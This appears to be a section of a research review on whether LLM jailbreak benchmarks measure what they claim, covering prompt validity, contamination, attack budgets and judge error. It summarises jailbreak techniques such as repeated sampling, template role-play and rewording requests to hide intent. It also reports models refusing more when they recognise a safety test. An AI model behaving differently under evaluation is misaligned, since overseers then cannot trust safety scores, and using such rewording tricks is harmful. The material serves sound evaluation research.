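Two benchmarks don't need the same procedure to measure the same harm, and sharing a procedure doesn't guarantee that they measure the same harm. To measure toxic speech in Canada, for example, testers would need different prompts in English and French, but they could apply one definition to both. Similarly, two cybercrime benchmarks can measure the same construct with entirely different prompts, as long as they define success the same way and sample from similar goals. Their attacks can differ too, if the researcher treats the attack as part of the method.

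A precise definition of harm is not enough either. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that testers could define harm as any reply containing the word "hibiscus", which would be clear but unrelated to safety.

### Harmless prompts in a harmful set

A test has content validity if its items cover the intended subject and nothing else. Some jailbreak benchmarks include prompts that fall outside their intended subject.

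In 2024, Junjie Chu and colleagues published 160 "harmful" prompts for a large comparison of jailbreaks. They wrote ten for each of 16 categories taken from the usage policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. Even without a jailbreak, the prompts succeeded 31% of the time on Llama 2 7B and 52% of the time on Vicuna 7B, another small open model. In some categories, including adult content, the rate was as high as 94%. These rates are surprising, especially for Llama 2, which is better known for refusing harmless questions.

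Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found that many were not harmful. The adult-content category, for example, included requests for tips on using adult dating apps and for an explanation of how adult websites charge their subscribers. Answering these requests would not violate the policies under any reasonable reading.

They also compared the ten prompts in the political category with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Answering would clearly break the policy for only one prompt. Seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. Many of the prompts ask whether the model *can* write campaign material, without naming a candidate or a cause. If the model replies that it can and asks for details, it has not produced anything the policy forbids. The one clear violation was a request for advice on targeting undecided voters with AI-generated messages, and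 Llama 3 refused it. Chu and colleagues had reported that jailbreaks in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite OpenAI's ban on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading. Their check is one team's reading of a vague policy, and others might classify the borderline prompts differently, but two of the ten prompts are allowed even if all seven borderline ones count as violations.

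Harmless prompts can greatly change how a benchmark agrees with others. If a share h of the prompts is truly harmful, then

$$\text{refusal rate} = h \times r_{\text{harmful}} + (1-h) \times r_{\text{harmless}}$$

where the two r's are the model's refusal rates on each kind of prompt. The score is therefore a mixture of resistance and over-refusal. Suppose that half the prompts are harmless. Model A refuses 90% of the harmful prompts and 10% of the harmless ones, so its score is 50%. Model B refuses 70% and 60%, so its score is 65%. The benchmark ranks B as safer, although B gives in to harmful requests more often and also turns away more ordinary users.

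A benchmark with only harmful prompts would rank A first. The two benchmarks would disagree, but not because either model has a special weakness. The flawed benchmark might agree quite well with another that has the same flaw. It would probably also agree with a test of over-refusal, and that agreement would be a failure of discriminant validity.

### How benchmarks define and sample cybercrime

Benchmarks made up entirely of harmful prompts can still test different harms. In *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, Young and Moody (2026) reviewed thirteen public prompt sets for testing whether models refuse to write malicious code. The sets range from 100 to 12,662 prompts. One sorts its prompts into thirteen families of malware, while others have no formal scheme. Young and Moody needed 22 categories to cover all thirteen sets, and they found little coverage of attacks on firmware,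 hardware, internet-connected devices and software supply chains. A model weak in one of these areas could do well on most of the sets. They conclude that refusal rates from different sets measure different constructs, even when papers report them under the same name.

An important difference between prompts is whether they ask for information or a working program. Young and Moody cite an unpublished study of their own, in which thirteen coding models refused nearly all requests for information about a harmful topic but fewer of the matching requests for code. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across models. With a gap as large as 71.8 points, a benchmark's mix of requests could determine its result. If the model with that gap refused every request for information, it would refuse about 86% of prompts on a benchmark with four information requests for every code request, and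 about 43% with the opposite mix. These figures suggest that benchmarks should score information and code requests separately, although others cannot yet check the figures.

Other tests grouped under cyber misuse differ even more in what they measure. Young and Moody exclude multiple-choice tests such as WMDP, because an answer is not a working program. They also exclude tests of whether a model's ordinary code contains accidental security holes, which researchers often confuse with tests of refusal. Their selection is not entirely consistent, since they exclude general jailbreak sets without a coding focus but include AdvBench and JailbreakBench among their thirteen benchmarks, although both cover many harms besides malicious code.

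General benchmarks also differ in how finely they categorize harm. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the breakdown for JailbreakBench. The other figures come from the benchmarks' own papers and from the check of the 160 prompts.

| Prompt set | Harm categories | Prompts in each |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 6 | At least 50 |
| JailbreakBench | 10 | 10 |
| Chu and colleagues' set | 16 | 10 |
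| SORRY-Bench | 44 | 10 |

On average, one StrongREJECT category is as broad as seven SORRY-Bench categories. A researcher who wants to correlate "the same harm" across the two must decide which categories to combine, and the correlation may depend on that choice. Success rates in small categories are also noisy. If the prompts are a random sample and an attack's true success rate is 30%, the standard error is about 14 percentage points with ten prompts and about 6 with fifty. Two categories with identical definitions could easily differ by 20 points by chance.

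Giving every category the same number of prompts is convenient, but some harmful requests are much more common than others. In the chatbot conversations that Yu and colleagues used, the most common of four kinds of harmful request was over a hundred times as common as the rarest. An overall ASR from equal categories therefore estimates α as if all these requests were equally common. Equal weighting may be sensible if the rare harms are the worst ones, but benchmark makers should say so.

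Prompt difficulty also varies by category. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a model a beginner's test on adult content and a graduate-level test on hate. If a model's ASR is 40% for cybercrime and 10% for harassment, the cybercrime prompts may simply be harder for it to resist. This is a serious problem for claims that a model is weak in one area, but less serious for correlations across models. Every model gets the same cybercrime prompts, and a set that is harder for all of them can still rank them correctly.

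### Prompts that benchmarks share

Differences in prompts can hide agreement between benchmarks, but benchmarks can also agree because they share prompts. Of the 100 harmful behaviours in JailbreakBench, 18 come from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench or from the 2023 competition whose prompts were later added to HarmBench. Chao and colleagues wrote the remaining 55. About 10% of StrongREJECT's 313 prompts also come from AdvBench and another 10% from an earlier collection called DAN. Souly and colleagues wrote 70%.

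The direct effect of copying is probably small, and a rough calculation shows why. A model's result on a prompt depends partly on its general resistance and partly on quirks of the prompt, such as a word that happens to trigger a refusal. If two benchmarks with n and m prompts have k in common, they share some of these quirks. As long as the quirks are unrelated from prompt to prompt and equally large, the errors they cause in the two scores correlate at

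$$\frac{k}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

For JailbreakBench and AdvBench, this is 18 divided by the square root of 100 × 520, or about 0.08. For JailbreakBench and HarmBench, it is about 0.12, assuming HarmBench kept all 27 behaviours. If such errors account for a fifth of the variance in each score, the copied prompts add only about 0.02 to the correlation between the benchmarks. They would add more, 0.09, for two short benchmarks with 100 prompts each and 45 in common.

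These figures may be too low, because many prompts within a benchmark are nearly the same. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) compared every pair of prompts in AdvBench and found that over 45% of the prompts were near-identical to others. At a looser threshold, only about 11% of AdvBench's prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench had far fewer duplicates, 16% at the same threshold. A later benchmark that copies one AdvBench prompt therefore also shares the quirks of that prompt's near-copies.

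Researchers still use AdvBench, although some now remove the duplicates. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on 50 AdvBench requests from a subset that earlier researchers had deduplicated. Other researchers use several related benchmarks together. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tested a new form of safety training on AdvBench and another set of direct requests, then on four "complementary" benchmarks that include HarmBench, JailbreakBench and SORRY-Bench. None of the four showed a consistent loss of safety. This evidence is useful but weaker than four independent confirmations, because nearly half of JailbreakBench comes from older sets, and Golchin and Wetter also list SORRY-Bench among the descendants of AdvBench and HarmBench.

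How benchmark makers select prompts can matter more than copying. Souly and colleagues kept only prompts that the latest models from the major companies refused. This was sensible for testing jailbreaks, because an attack can only break a safeguard that exists. But it also guaranteed that those models would do well on the prompts without a jailbreak, since any prompt that would have exposed a gap in their safety training was excluded. The same models would also appear safe on other benchmarks built this way, which would all miss the same gaps.

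### Public prompts and obvious wording

Anyone can download these benchmarks, including companies that train models. A company might add the prompts to its safety training on purpose or collect them by accident with other internet text. Researchers call this contamination. Chouldechova and colleagues give it as an example of how the same procedure can stop being valid. If developers trained the new version of a system on the benchmark, its score is no longer comparable with the old version's.

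Training on public prompts invalidates a benchmark score when the model learns to refuse those particular prompts and little else. Several benchmarks could then give the model similarly high safety scores because they contain the same prompts or close variants of them. The higher score is valid if training teaches the model to refuse a whole class of harmful requests.

There is little direct evidence of how common contamination is. Yu and colleagues name it as a risk and recommend ways to detect it, but they do not measure it. JailbreakBench allows a small test because it mixes old and new prompts. If models had memorized the old prompts, attacks should succeed less often on those than on the new ones. Chao and colleagues found that the success rates of three attacks were fairly similar across sources, and in many cases lower on the *new* prompts. They think this is because the old and new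 prompts cover different mixes of harm. This is mild evidence against contamination in the models of early 2024. But only 18 of the prompts come from AdvBench, so the standard error of the success rate on them could be as high as 12 percentage points, and the public prompts have since had more than two years to spread into training data. Comparing fixed prompts with newly generated ones is a better test.

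Many benchmark prompts also state their harmful purpose more openly than a careful attacker would. When Golchin and Wetter reworded AdvBench requests to remove the openly harmful language while keeping the intent, the average ASR across ten models rose from about 4% to 88%. Rewording can also change what is being requested, which may explain some of the rise. Even a much smaller effect would matter for convergent validity, because two benchmarks with openly harmful wording may agree on which models recognise such wording, and that agreement would be little evidence of which models resist a careful attacker. Scores would also agree across harms, since a model that reacts strongly to alarming words would do well on cybercrime, harassment and biology alike, which might look like evidence of one general trait.

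### Tests that models recognise

Openly harmful wording can also reveal that a request is a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers usually detect it in the chain of thought, the reasoning that some models write before they answer, where a model may write that the user is probably checking its limits.

Models fairly often remark that a prompt looks like a test. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) found such remarks on 7% to 23% of a sample of HarmBench prompts, depending on which of three open models was tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) reports rates from 12.6% to 51.8% across several combinations of open models and safety benchmarks. Models may also recognise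 a test without mentioning it, so these figures could underestimate how often they recognise one.

Recognizing a test matters for a safety score if it changes the model's answers. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving four open models the same requests, in English and five Indian languages, with and without a note saying that the conversation was a formal safety evaluation. The note raised refusals of harmful requests by 13.8 percentage points on average and refusals of harmless requests by 3.9. A weaker note, which said only that an AI safety team would review the logs, raised refusals of harmful requests by 7.1 points. A note about logging for service quality raised them by 2.5, so monitoring alone seems to explain little of the effect.

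The size of the effect varies greatly between models. *Evaluation Faking* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ran StrongREJECT with a role-play jailbreak, then repeated it with a system prompt describing the evaluation in detail. The share of safe replies changed as follows for five of the 17 models.

| Model | No mention of a test | Told about the test |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 55% | 55% |
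| DeepSeek-V3 | 55% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 12% |
| Mistral Large | 3% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 34% |

The two models at the top of the table tie in the ordinary test, but one is far ahead when both are told about the evaluation. Being told also moves Mistral Large from slightly below Qwen2.5-7B to far above it. All of these models are old, and telling a model about a test is a much stronger cue than most benchmarks contain. In the ordinary test, DeepSeek-V3 recognised the evaluation only 3% of the time and Mistral Large never did, so recognition probably had little effect on their ordinary scores.

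Another approach is to compare runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) ran Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 harmful prompts, chosen because they produced the most awareness of being tested. The model refused in 34.7% of runs that didn't mention a test, 79.8% of runs that mentioned a safety test, and 42.6% of runs that mentioned a test of its abilities. A model that recognises a test may therefore mistake a safety test for an ability test and try to complete the harmful task.

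This comparison can't show that awareness of being tested causes refusals, since the model might refuse the prompts that look most like safety tests anyway. The effect on the overall score is also smaller than the 45-point gap suggests, because the model mentioned no test in about two thirds of runs. If awareness caused the whole difference, removing it would lower the overall refusal rate of 44.7% by 10 points. The change would probably be smaller on ordinary prompts, which produce less awareness.

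Experiments that alter a model's internal activity give less consistent results. Abdelnabi and Salem increased and decreased the signals associated with test awareness and found no significant change in compliance on HarmBench, though they note that their judge may have missed partial refusals. On a separate set of harmful tasks with a simulated tool, the direction of the effect depended on the model. Suppressing awareness raised the share of realistic harmful tasks that Qwen3-32B carried out from 20% to 42%. For QwQ-32B, suppressing awareness lowered the share somewhat, and increasing awareness raised it from 36% to 56%. Awareness may sometimes lead a model to treat the task as a harmless exercise.

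Feng and colleagues offer a possible reason why these experiments are hard to interpret. They identified about 5,000 neurons that were unusually active or inactive when a model mentioned a test, and held them at their ordinary average level. Mentions of tests almost disappeared, and in QwQ-32B refusals also fell, even in runs where the model had not mentioned a test. The change in mentions explained only 4% to 10% of the fall in refusals. When Feng and colleagues preserved the part of the neurons' output that supports refusal, about half of the lost refusals came back. The same neurons seem to contribute to both test awareness and refusal. A researcher who suppresses awareness to see how a model behaves in real use may therefore also be weakening its safeguards directly.

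The evidence suggests that recognising a test affects models' safety scores, but it does not support a single correction for every model. The importance of this effect for convergent validity depends on how it varies between models. If recognising a test raised every model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points, all the scores would be too optimistic, but the rankings and correlations would stay the same. If the effect varies, the rankings can be wrong on every benchmark. Suppose that model A refuses 70% of harmful requests in real use and 72% in tests, while model B refuses 60% in real use and 85% in tests. B would then rank as safer on every benchmark that the models recognise, even though A is safer in real use.

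Training may make such differences larger. Feng and colleagues compared three stages in the training of OLMo 3, an open model, and found similar rates of voiced awareness after the first two but a much higher rate after the last, which used reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Two models with equally good safeguards could therefore score differently because one had more of this kind of training.

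If models recognise every method in a multitrait-multimethod matrix as a test, the effect will look like a general trait of resistance, and the matrix can't separate the two. Researchers need at least one method that models don't recognise as a test. Garg and colleagues' design is a partial substitute, because the difference between a model's scores with and without the note shows how strongly it reacts to an explicit signal. But a plain request for something openly harmful may already look like a test, so even the version without the note is an imperfect baseline.

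## How attack effort and counting rules change the score

Two benchmarks with the same prompts and the same judge can rank models differently if one allows the attacker more tries. Chouldechova and colleagues stress that an attack success rate (ASR) is the share of *goals* achieved, not the share of attacks that succeed. A phishing email obtained on the fiftieth attempt usually counts the same as one obtained on the first, so the number of attempts is part of what the score measures.

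### One try and many tries

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and fulfil it the next time. Let p be the chance that a single try at a particular request succeeds. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of K tries succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

The one-try ASR is the average of p over the prompts in the benchmark. The best-of-K ASR counts a goal as reached if any of the K tries worked, so it is the average of the formula above over the same prompts. Even if p is only 1%, the attacker has about a 60% chance of success within 90 tries and a 98% chance within 392.

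Two models can swap ranks as K grows. Suppose Model A gives harmful help with probability 0.2 on every prompt, while Model B always gives it on 30% of the prompts and never on the rest.

| Tries per prompt | ASR of Model A | ASR of Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30% |
| 2 | 36% | 30% |
| 10 | 89% | 30% |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 30% |

Model A looks safer than Model B if a tester asks once, but less safe if the tester asks even twice. Both results are correct, because B is more likely to help someone who asks only once, while a patient attacker can eventually get anything from A. A one-try benchmark and a best-of-50 benchmark would therefore rank these models in opposite order even if both had perfect prompts and a perfect judge.

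Real models fall somewhere between A and B. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe how p varies across prompts with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, α and β. For a large number of tries N, the ASR is then approximately

$$1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

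where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Only the last term depends on N, so α determines how fast the attacker runs through the remaining goals. With ten times as many tries, the share of goals still out of reach falls to a tenth of its previous size if α is 1, but only to 63% of it if α is 0.2. A low α means that p is close to zero for many prompts. Two models could both have a one-try ASR of 20% and then reach 93% (α = 1, β = 4) and 61% (α = 0.2, β = 0.8) after 50 tries.

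Feng, Liu and colleagues tested two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, using 159 HarmBench prompts, and found that the attacks' ranking reversed with more tries. One attack randomly changes letters and capitalisation, and the other uses a model trained to write attack text. The random changes did worse on the first try but were ahead by the fifteenth. After 1,000 tries, they had succeeded on 93% of the prompts, compared with 75% for the trained attacker.

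More tries don't always make a test more informative. Under a third attack, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B both had an ASR above 98% after 1,000 tries, so their scores barely differed. Testers can also predict the ASR after 1,000 tries without running them all. With 100 tries per prompt, the fitted curve's predictions were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points. Estimating each prompt's p separately gave an average error of 12 points, because this method assumes that if 100 tries on a prompt all fail, no later try can succeed.

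The curve assumes independent tries, so it doesn't fit attacks that are adjusted after each refusal. More tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of safe replies as harmful, a perfectly safe model would have an ASR of about 63% after 100 tries.

### An unequal comparison and a simple baseline

Published comparisons sometimes give one attack far more tries than another. In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues tested two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model now several generations old. Their own attack varied the model's text-generation settings without changing the prompt. Its ASR was 0.89, compared with 0.31 for a well-known attack that searches for a string of characters to add to the prompt, and they concluded that their attack was more effective.

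Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the set-up and found that the two attacks' scores measure different things. For each prompt, the first attack collected eight replies under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the one most likely to count as harmful. The second, a character search, ran for 500 steps, but the testers took only one reply, to the final string. A fairer comparison would have let the second attack use 392 of its 500 intermediate strings. Chouldechova and colleagues did not run that comparison, so either attack could be the better one.

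Chouldechova and colleagues tested whether the model's settings affected the attack success rate (ASR) by taking 49 replies per prompt under each setting. The most important setting is temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely word, so repeating a request gives nearly the same reply each time. The one-try ASR stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 ASR climbed as the replies became more random.

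The formula explains the difference. A higher temperature lowered the chance of success on many prompts but raised it slightly above zero on others. If p falls from 0.5 to 0.3 on one prompt, the attacker still almost certainly succeeds within 49 tries. If p rises from 0 to 0.05 on another, the chance of success within 49 tries rises from 0% to 92%. The average p falls, but the best-of-49 score is much higher.

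Repetition alone can therefore produce a score similar to that of a sophisticated jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 prompts from the earlier comparison of jailbreaks to Llama 2 7B Chat, another historical model, without any attack. With 50 replies per prompt at a temperature of 2.0, the ASR was 0.83. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original comparison had reached 0.88 on this model, and most had stayed below 0.6. The two studies used different judges, and many of the 160 prompts were not really harmful, so 0.83 probably overstates the danger. It is still a useful baseline, because if a jailbreak can't beat plain repetition, there is no evidence that its wording has any effect.

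Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test with more clearly harmful requests and a more ordinary temperature of 0.8, the default in a popular program for running open models. When they sent each of 50 AdvBench requests once, Llama 2 7B Chat gave no harmful answers. When they sent each request 100 times, a language-model judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. One author, who read the answers informally, put the share at about 42%. So, at least for this old model, a score of zero with one try per request is weak evidence of safety against someone who keeps asking.

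### Four levels of attack

Benchmarks differ in how far they let attackers go beyond repeating a request. A direct request mainly tests whether the model is willing to help. A fixed attack puts every request into the same prepared wording, so it tests resistance to a particular trick. An adaptive attack uses the model's replies to improve the next attempt. A multi-turn attack spreads the request over a conversation in which each message may look harmless.

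A model can be strong at one of these levels and weak at another. For example, a model trained to recognise a well-known role-play prompt would score well on a benchmark of fixed attacks, but that score would be little evidence of how it behaves over a long conversation. In *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) also warn that two attacks with similar success rates may exploit quite different weaknesses.

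Harder levels usually allow more tries, so the difference between levels is easy to exaggerate. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that its attack succeeded 86% of the time with five turns and 35% with one. Part of this gain may come from gradual persuasion, but five turns also give the attack more chances to succeed. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) addresses this by limiting multi-turn attacks to one conversation of at most five turns and giving single-message attacks roughly the same number of calls to the target model.

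*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of effort by running five multi-turn attacks on four models under two sets of limits. The first kept each attack's original settings and allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target. The second allowed at most ten exchanges and no restarts. Under the second set of limits, one attack's ASR on GPT-5 fell from 81% to 46%. Another attack, which steers the conversation gradually and depends less on restarts, stayed at about 24%.

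The ranking of the models was steadier than the ranking of the attacks. GPT-5 had the lowest ASR under all five attacks with both budgets, but the size of its lead depended on the budget. Under the attack that fell to 46%, GPT-5's ASR was only about 3 percentage points lower than Llama 3 8B's with the large budget and 17 points lower with the small one. Four models are too few to say much about rankings in general, and GPT-5 was much newer than the other three.

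### Direct and attacked rankings in ForesightSafety Bench

*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers more models and tests the same harmful requests with and without jailbreaks. The jailbreaks were five fixed role-play templates from a public collection. For general harms such as privacy violations, crime and hate, 18 models have both scores. Tong and colleagues describe a "substantial reshuffling" of the rankings, and some of the changes are large.

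| Model | Direct requests | With templates |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.3% | 11.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.3% | 30.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 11.7% | 45.3% |

Attack templates lowered the success rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. One likely reason is that the templates are well known, and a model trained on them may refuse as soon as it sees one. The counting rule also contributes, because it averages over the five templates. This can be inferred from the attacked scores, which move in steps of 0.4 percentage points, or one reply in 250, with 50 prompts in each category. A real attacker could try the plain request and all five templates, and would then do at least as well as with the plain request alone.

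The choice between these rules can change the score a great deal. If each of five templates worked on a different fifth of the goals, the average template and the best single template would both succeed on 20% of them, but an attacker who tried all five would succeed on 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that earlier papers had used "Top-1" ASR to mean both the success rate of the best single template and the rate of success with any of them.

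The benchmark also tested the same 18 models on a separate set of requests about harms in particular industries, such as finance and healthcare. The two request sets and the two ways of asking form a small multitrait-multimethod matrix. The rank correlations between the published average scores are as follows.

| | General, direct | Industry, direct | General, templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry, direct | 0.71 | | |
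| General, templates | 0.30 | 0.21 | |
| Industry, templates | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.92 |

This fails Campbell and Fiske's third criterion by a wide margin. Results for the same harms correlate at only 0.30 and 0.26 across different ways of asking, compared with 0.71 and 0.92 for different harms tested with the same way of asking. For these models, knowing whether a test used the templates would help more in predicting its ranking than knowing which set of harms it covered.

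However, the two sets overlap on topics such as privacy violations and misinformation, so some of the 0.92 correlation probably reflects shared content. The direct scores are also noisy, since 11 of the 18 models gave at most four harmful replies to the 300 general requests. But noise alone can't explain the low correlations, because the two direct rankings would not correlate at 0.71 if the direct scores were mostly noise. With 18 models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.30 runs from about -0.19 to 0.67, so direct requests and templates could be unrelated or moderately related.

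On a third set, about dangerous science, the correlation between direct and attacked rankings was negative, at -0.62 across 13 models. This figure deserves less weight because the direct scores all lay between 23% and 29%, so a few different replies could have changed the order. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 25% on direct requests and under 2% with the templates, which again suggests that the templates triggered refusals. These results don't show how the models would have done against an adaptive attacker.

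### What has to match before comparing two rates

To compare two attack success rates (ASRs), both have to use the same number of tries and the same rule for combining them. A paper should say whether its ASR counts individual replies, goals reached by any attempt, or goals reached by one chosen attack. If the baseline is plain requests with no attack, those requests need as many tries as the attack had.

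Sampling settings must also match, because temperature changes how much an attacker gains by repeating a request. When a deployed model samples with some randomness, a test at zero temperature can miss failures that users would eventually see.

Attacker access includes whether the attacker can see the model's internal workings or only its replies, and whether they practised on the target. Feng, Liu and colleagues trained their attacker on Llama 3 8B. After 1,000 tries, it reached every goal on Llama 3.1 8B but only 75% of goals on GPT-4.1-mini. Concluding from this that GPT-4.1-mini is safer would be risky, because the attacker was trained on a close relative of Llama 3.1 8B.

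Budget covers the rest of the attacker's effort, such as computing time and help from other models. Equal numbers of replies don't guarantee equal budgets. On Vicuna 7B, Nguyen and colleagues found that an attack that rewrites requests beat a fictional-story attack by 64% to 32%. When they allowed both attacks at most five replies per goal, the story attack won by 66% to 16%. The comparison doesn't show how much the number of replies mattered, because the change gave the story attack more replies and also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one.

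Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting attack success at several numbers of tries instead of a single number. For Models A and B, this would show their ranking reversing between the first and second tries. Researchers could also compare two benchmarks at the same number of tries, then check separately whether the models that resist one request also resist a hundred.

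## How the choice of judge changes scores and rankings

Two benchmarks can use the same prompts and the same number of tries and still disagree, because their judges count different replies as harmful. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran several published judges on the same 330 replies from GPT-4o mini to jailbreak attempts. Human labelers counted 73 of the replies (22%) as successful jailbreaks. The paper's error rates imply an ASR of about 92% under JailbreakRadar's judge and about 8% under StrongREJECT's. Both judges used GPT-4o mini to grade the replies, so the gap comes from their instructions and scoring rules.

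### What each kind of judge miscounts

Searching for stock refusal phrases takes little compute and is easy to reproduce, but it counts rambling, useless replies as successful attacks and helpful replies that begin with an apology as failed ones. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Lingrui Mei and colleagues in which phrase matching gave one attack an ASR of zero on every model, while a different judge gave the same attack an ASR as high as 43%, even on GPT models.

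Moderation classifiers check for harmful content, not whether a response answers the request, so they can flag an insulting refusal and miss politely worded instructions for a crime. In the JailMeter comparison, a judge that searched for refusal phrases and then applied Llama Guard, Meta's moderation model, found none of the 73 successful jailbreaks.

HarmBench's classifier has a narrower task. Given a description of a harmful behaviour and a reply, it classifies whether the reply is an example of that behaviour. Trained classifiers can still fail on text unlike their training data. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, who compared text-generation settings with a character search, had to filter out replies made up only of technical markers because their classifier counted them as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues also suspect judge error when the attack success rate falls as replies get longer,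 since extra text at the end would rarely make a harmful answer harmless.

A language model with written instructions can judge a reply by its meaning, but its verdict depends heavily on those instructions. JailbreakRadar has its judge count a relevant reply as a success if it expresses willingness to help, even if the help is incomplete or fictional. StrongREJECT has its judge rate how specific and convincing the reply is. Role-play and other leftovers from the jailbreak can also mislead a language model judge, and it may favour text that it wrote itself.

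Researchers usually check automated judges against human labels, but people also disagree, and their labels depend on the definition they are given. Huang and colleagues counted only complete answers as successes, so a reply with half the steps for making a weapon would be a failure in their data. A panel of several judges misses more harmful replies if every judge must flag a reply, and raises more false alarms if one flag is enough.

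### Six judges compared with human labels

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six automated judges on two sets of human-labelled replies. Four came from HarmBench, JailbreakBench, JailbreakRadar and StrongREJECT. The fifth, JADES, splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. The sixth, JailMeter, extracts the relevant parts of a reply before judging them. The HarmBench judge kept its own classifier, and the other five used the same Qwen model, modified to refuse less.

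The first dataset, JailbreakQR, has 400 replies from four older models under five attacks. Three people labelled each reply as failed, partly successful or successful, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.823. Mu counted partial successes as successes. The second dataset, from the JailMeter paper, has 330 replies and is harder because it excludes obvious refusals.

Two datasets were used to compare the judges, the first from the creators of JADES and the second from the creators of JailMeter. JADES agreed with people most often, on 92.3% of the first dataset and 95.2% of the second. StrongREJECT came next, with 89.5% and 93.0%, and HarmBench's classifier was third, with 88.3% on the first. JADES also had the lowest false positive rates, 5.8% and 3.9%. Having the same creators as the first dataset could have given JADES an advantage there, but it also came first on the second.

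Accuracy on the second set is easy to overrate, because a judge that called every reply a failure would be right 78% of the time. JailbreakBench's judge was right 85.5% of the time, but more than a third of the replies it counted as successes were actually failures, and it missed about a quarter of the real successes. These errors nearly cancel out, so the implied ASR is about 26%, fairly close to the true 22%. There is no reason to expect them to cancel out on another model's replies.

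In the original JailMeter comparison, StrongREJECT found only 26% of the successful jailbreaks with GPT-4o mini as the judge model. Mu's figures imply that it found about 89% on the same replies with the Qwen model. The two papers may have used different cut-offs for a success, so the judge model may not explain the whole change. Still, a paper that says only that it used "the StrongREJECT judge" leaves out an important detail, which is the model it ran on.

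Mu's results support using structured judges such as JADES and StrongREJECT. But both datasets are small and in English, and their replies come from old models, so the error rates may not hold for current models.

### Why equal accuracy can still mislead

Even an accurate judge can produce a false difference between models. Let α be the true share of requests that get a harmful reply. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of those harmful replies that the judge counts as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of all other replies that it wrongly counts as successes. The first group contributes TPR × α to the score and the second contributes FPR × (1 − α), so the expected score with one try per request is

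$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR} \times \alpha + \mathrm{FPR} \times (1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally unsafe systems.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate, α | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The formula gives 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46 for A and 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 for B, so B looks 14 points less safe. The judge is right 80% of the time on both systems, but it misses more harmful replies from A and wrongly flags more harmless replies from B. More prompts would not remove the gap, because it comes from these systematic errors.

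If the judge has the same TPR and FPR on every model, the measured gap between two models equals the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, a true gap of 20 points is measured as 12. The ranking stays the same as long as the TPR is higher than the FPR.

False positives matter most for the safest models. Suppose a model gives harmful help 2% of the time, and the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05. The expected ASR is 6.7%, and nearly three quarters of it comes from false positives. A model that gives harmful help 4% of the time would score lower, at 4.6%, if the judge's FPR on its replies were 0.01.

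Judges' error rates seem to differ between the models being judged. In 2024, Maksym Andriushchenko, Francesco Croce and Nicolas Flammarion noted that Claude 2.1 had an unusual way of responding safely, and that both their phrase-matching rules and their GPT-4 judge often counted these responses as harmful. They rarely saw this with other models.

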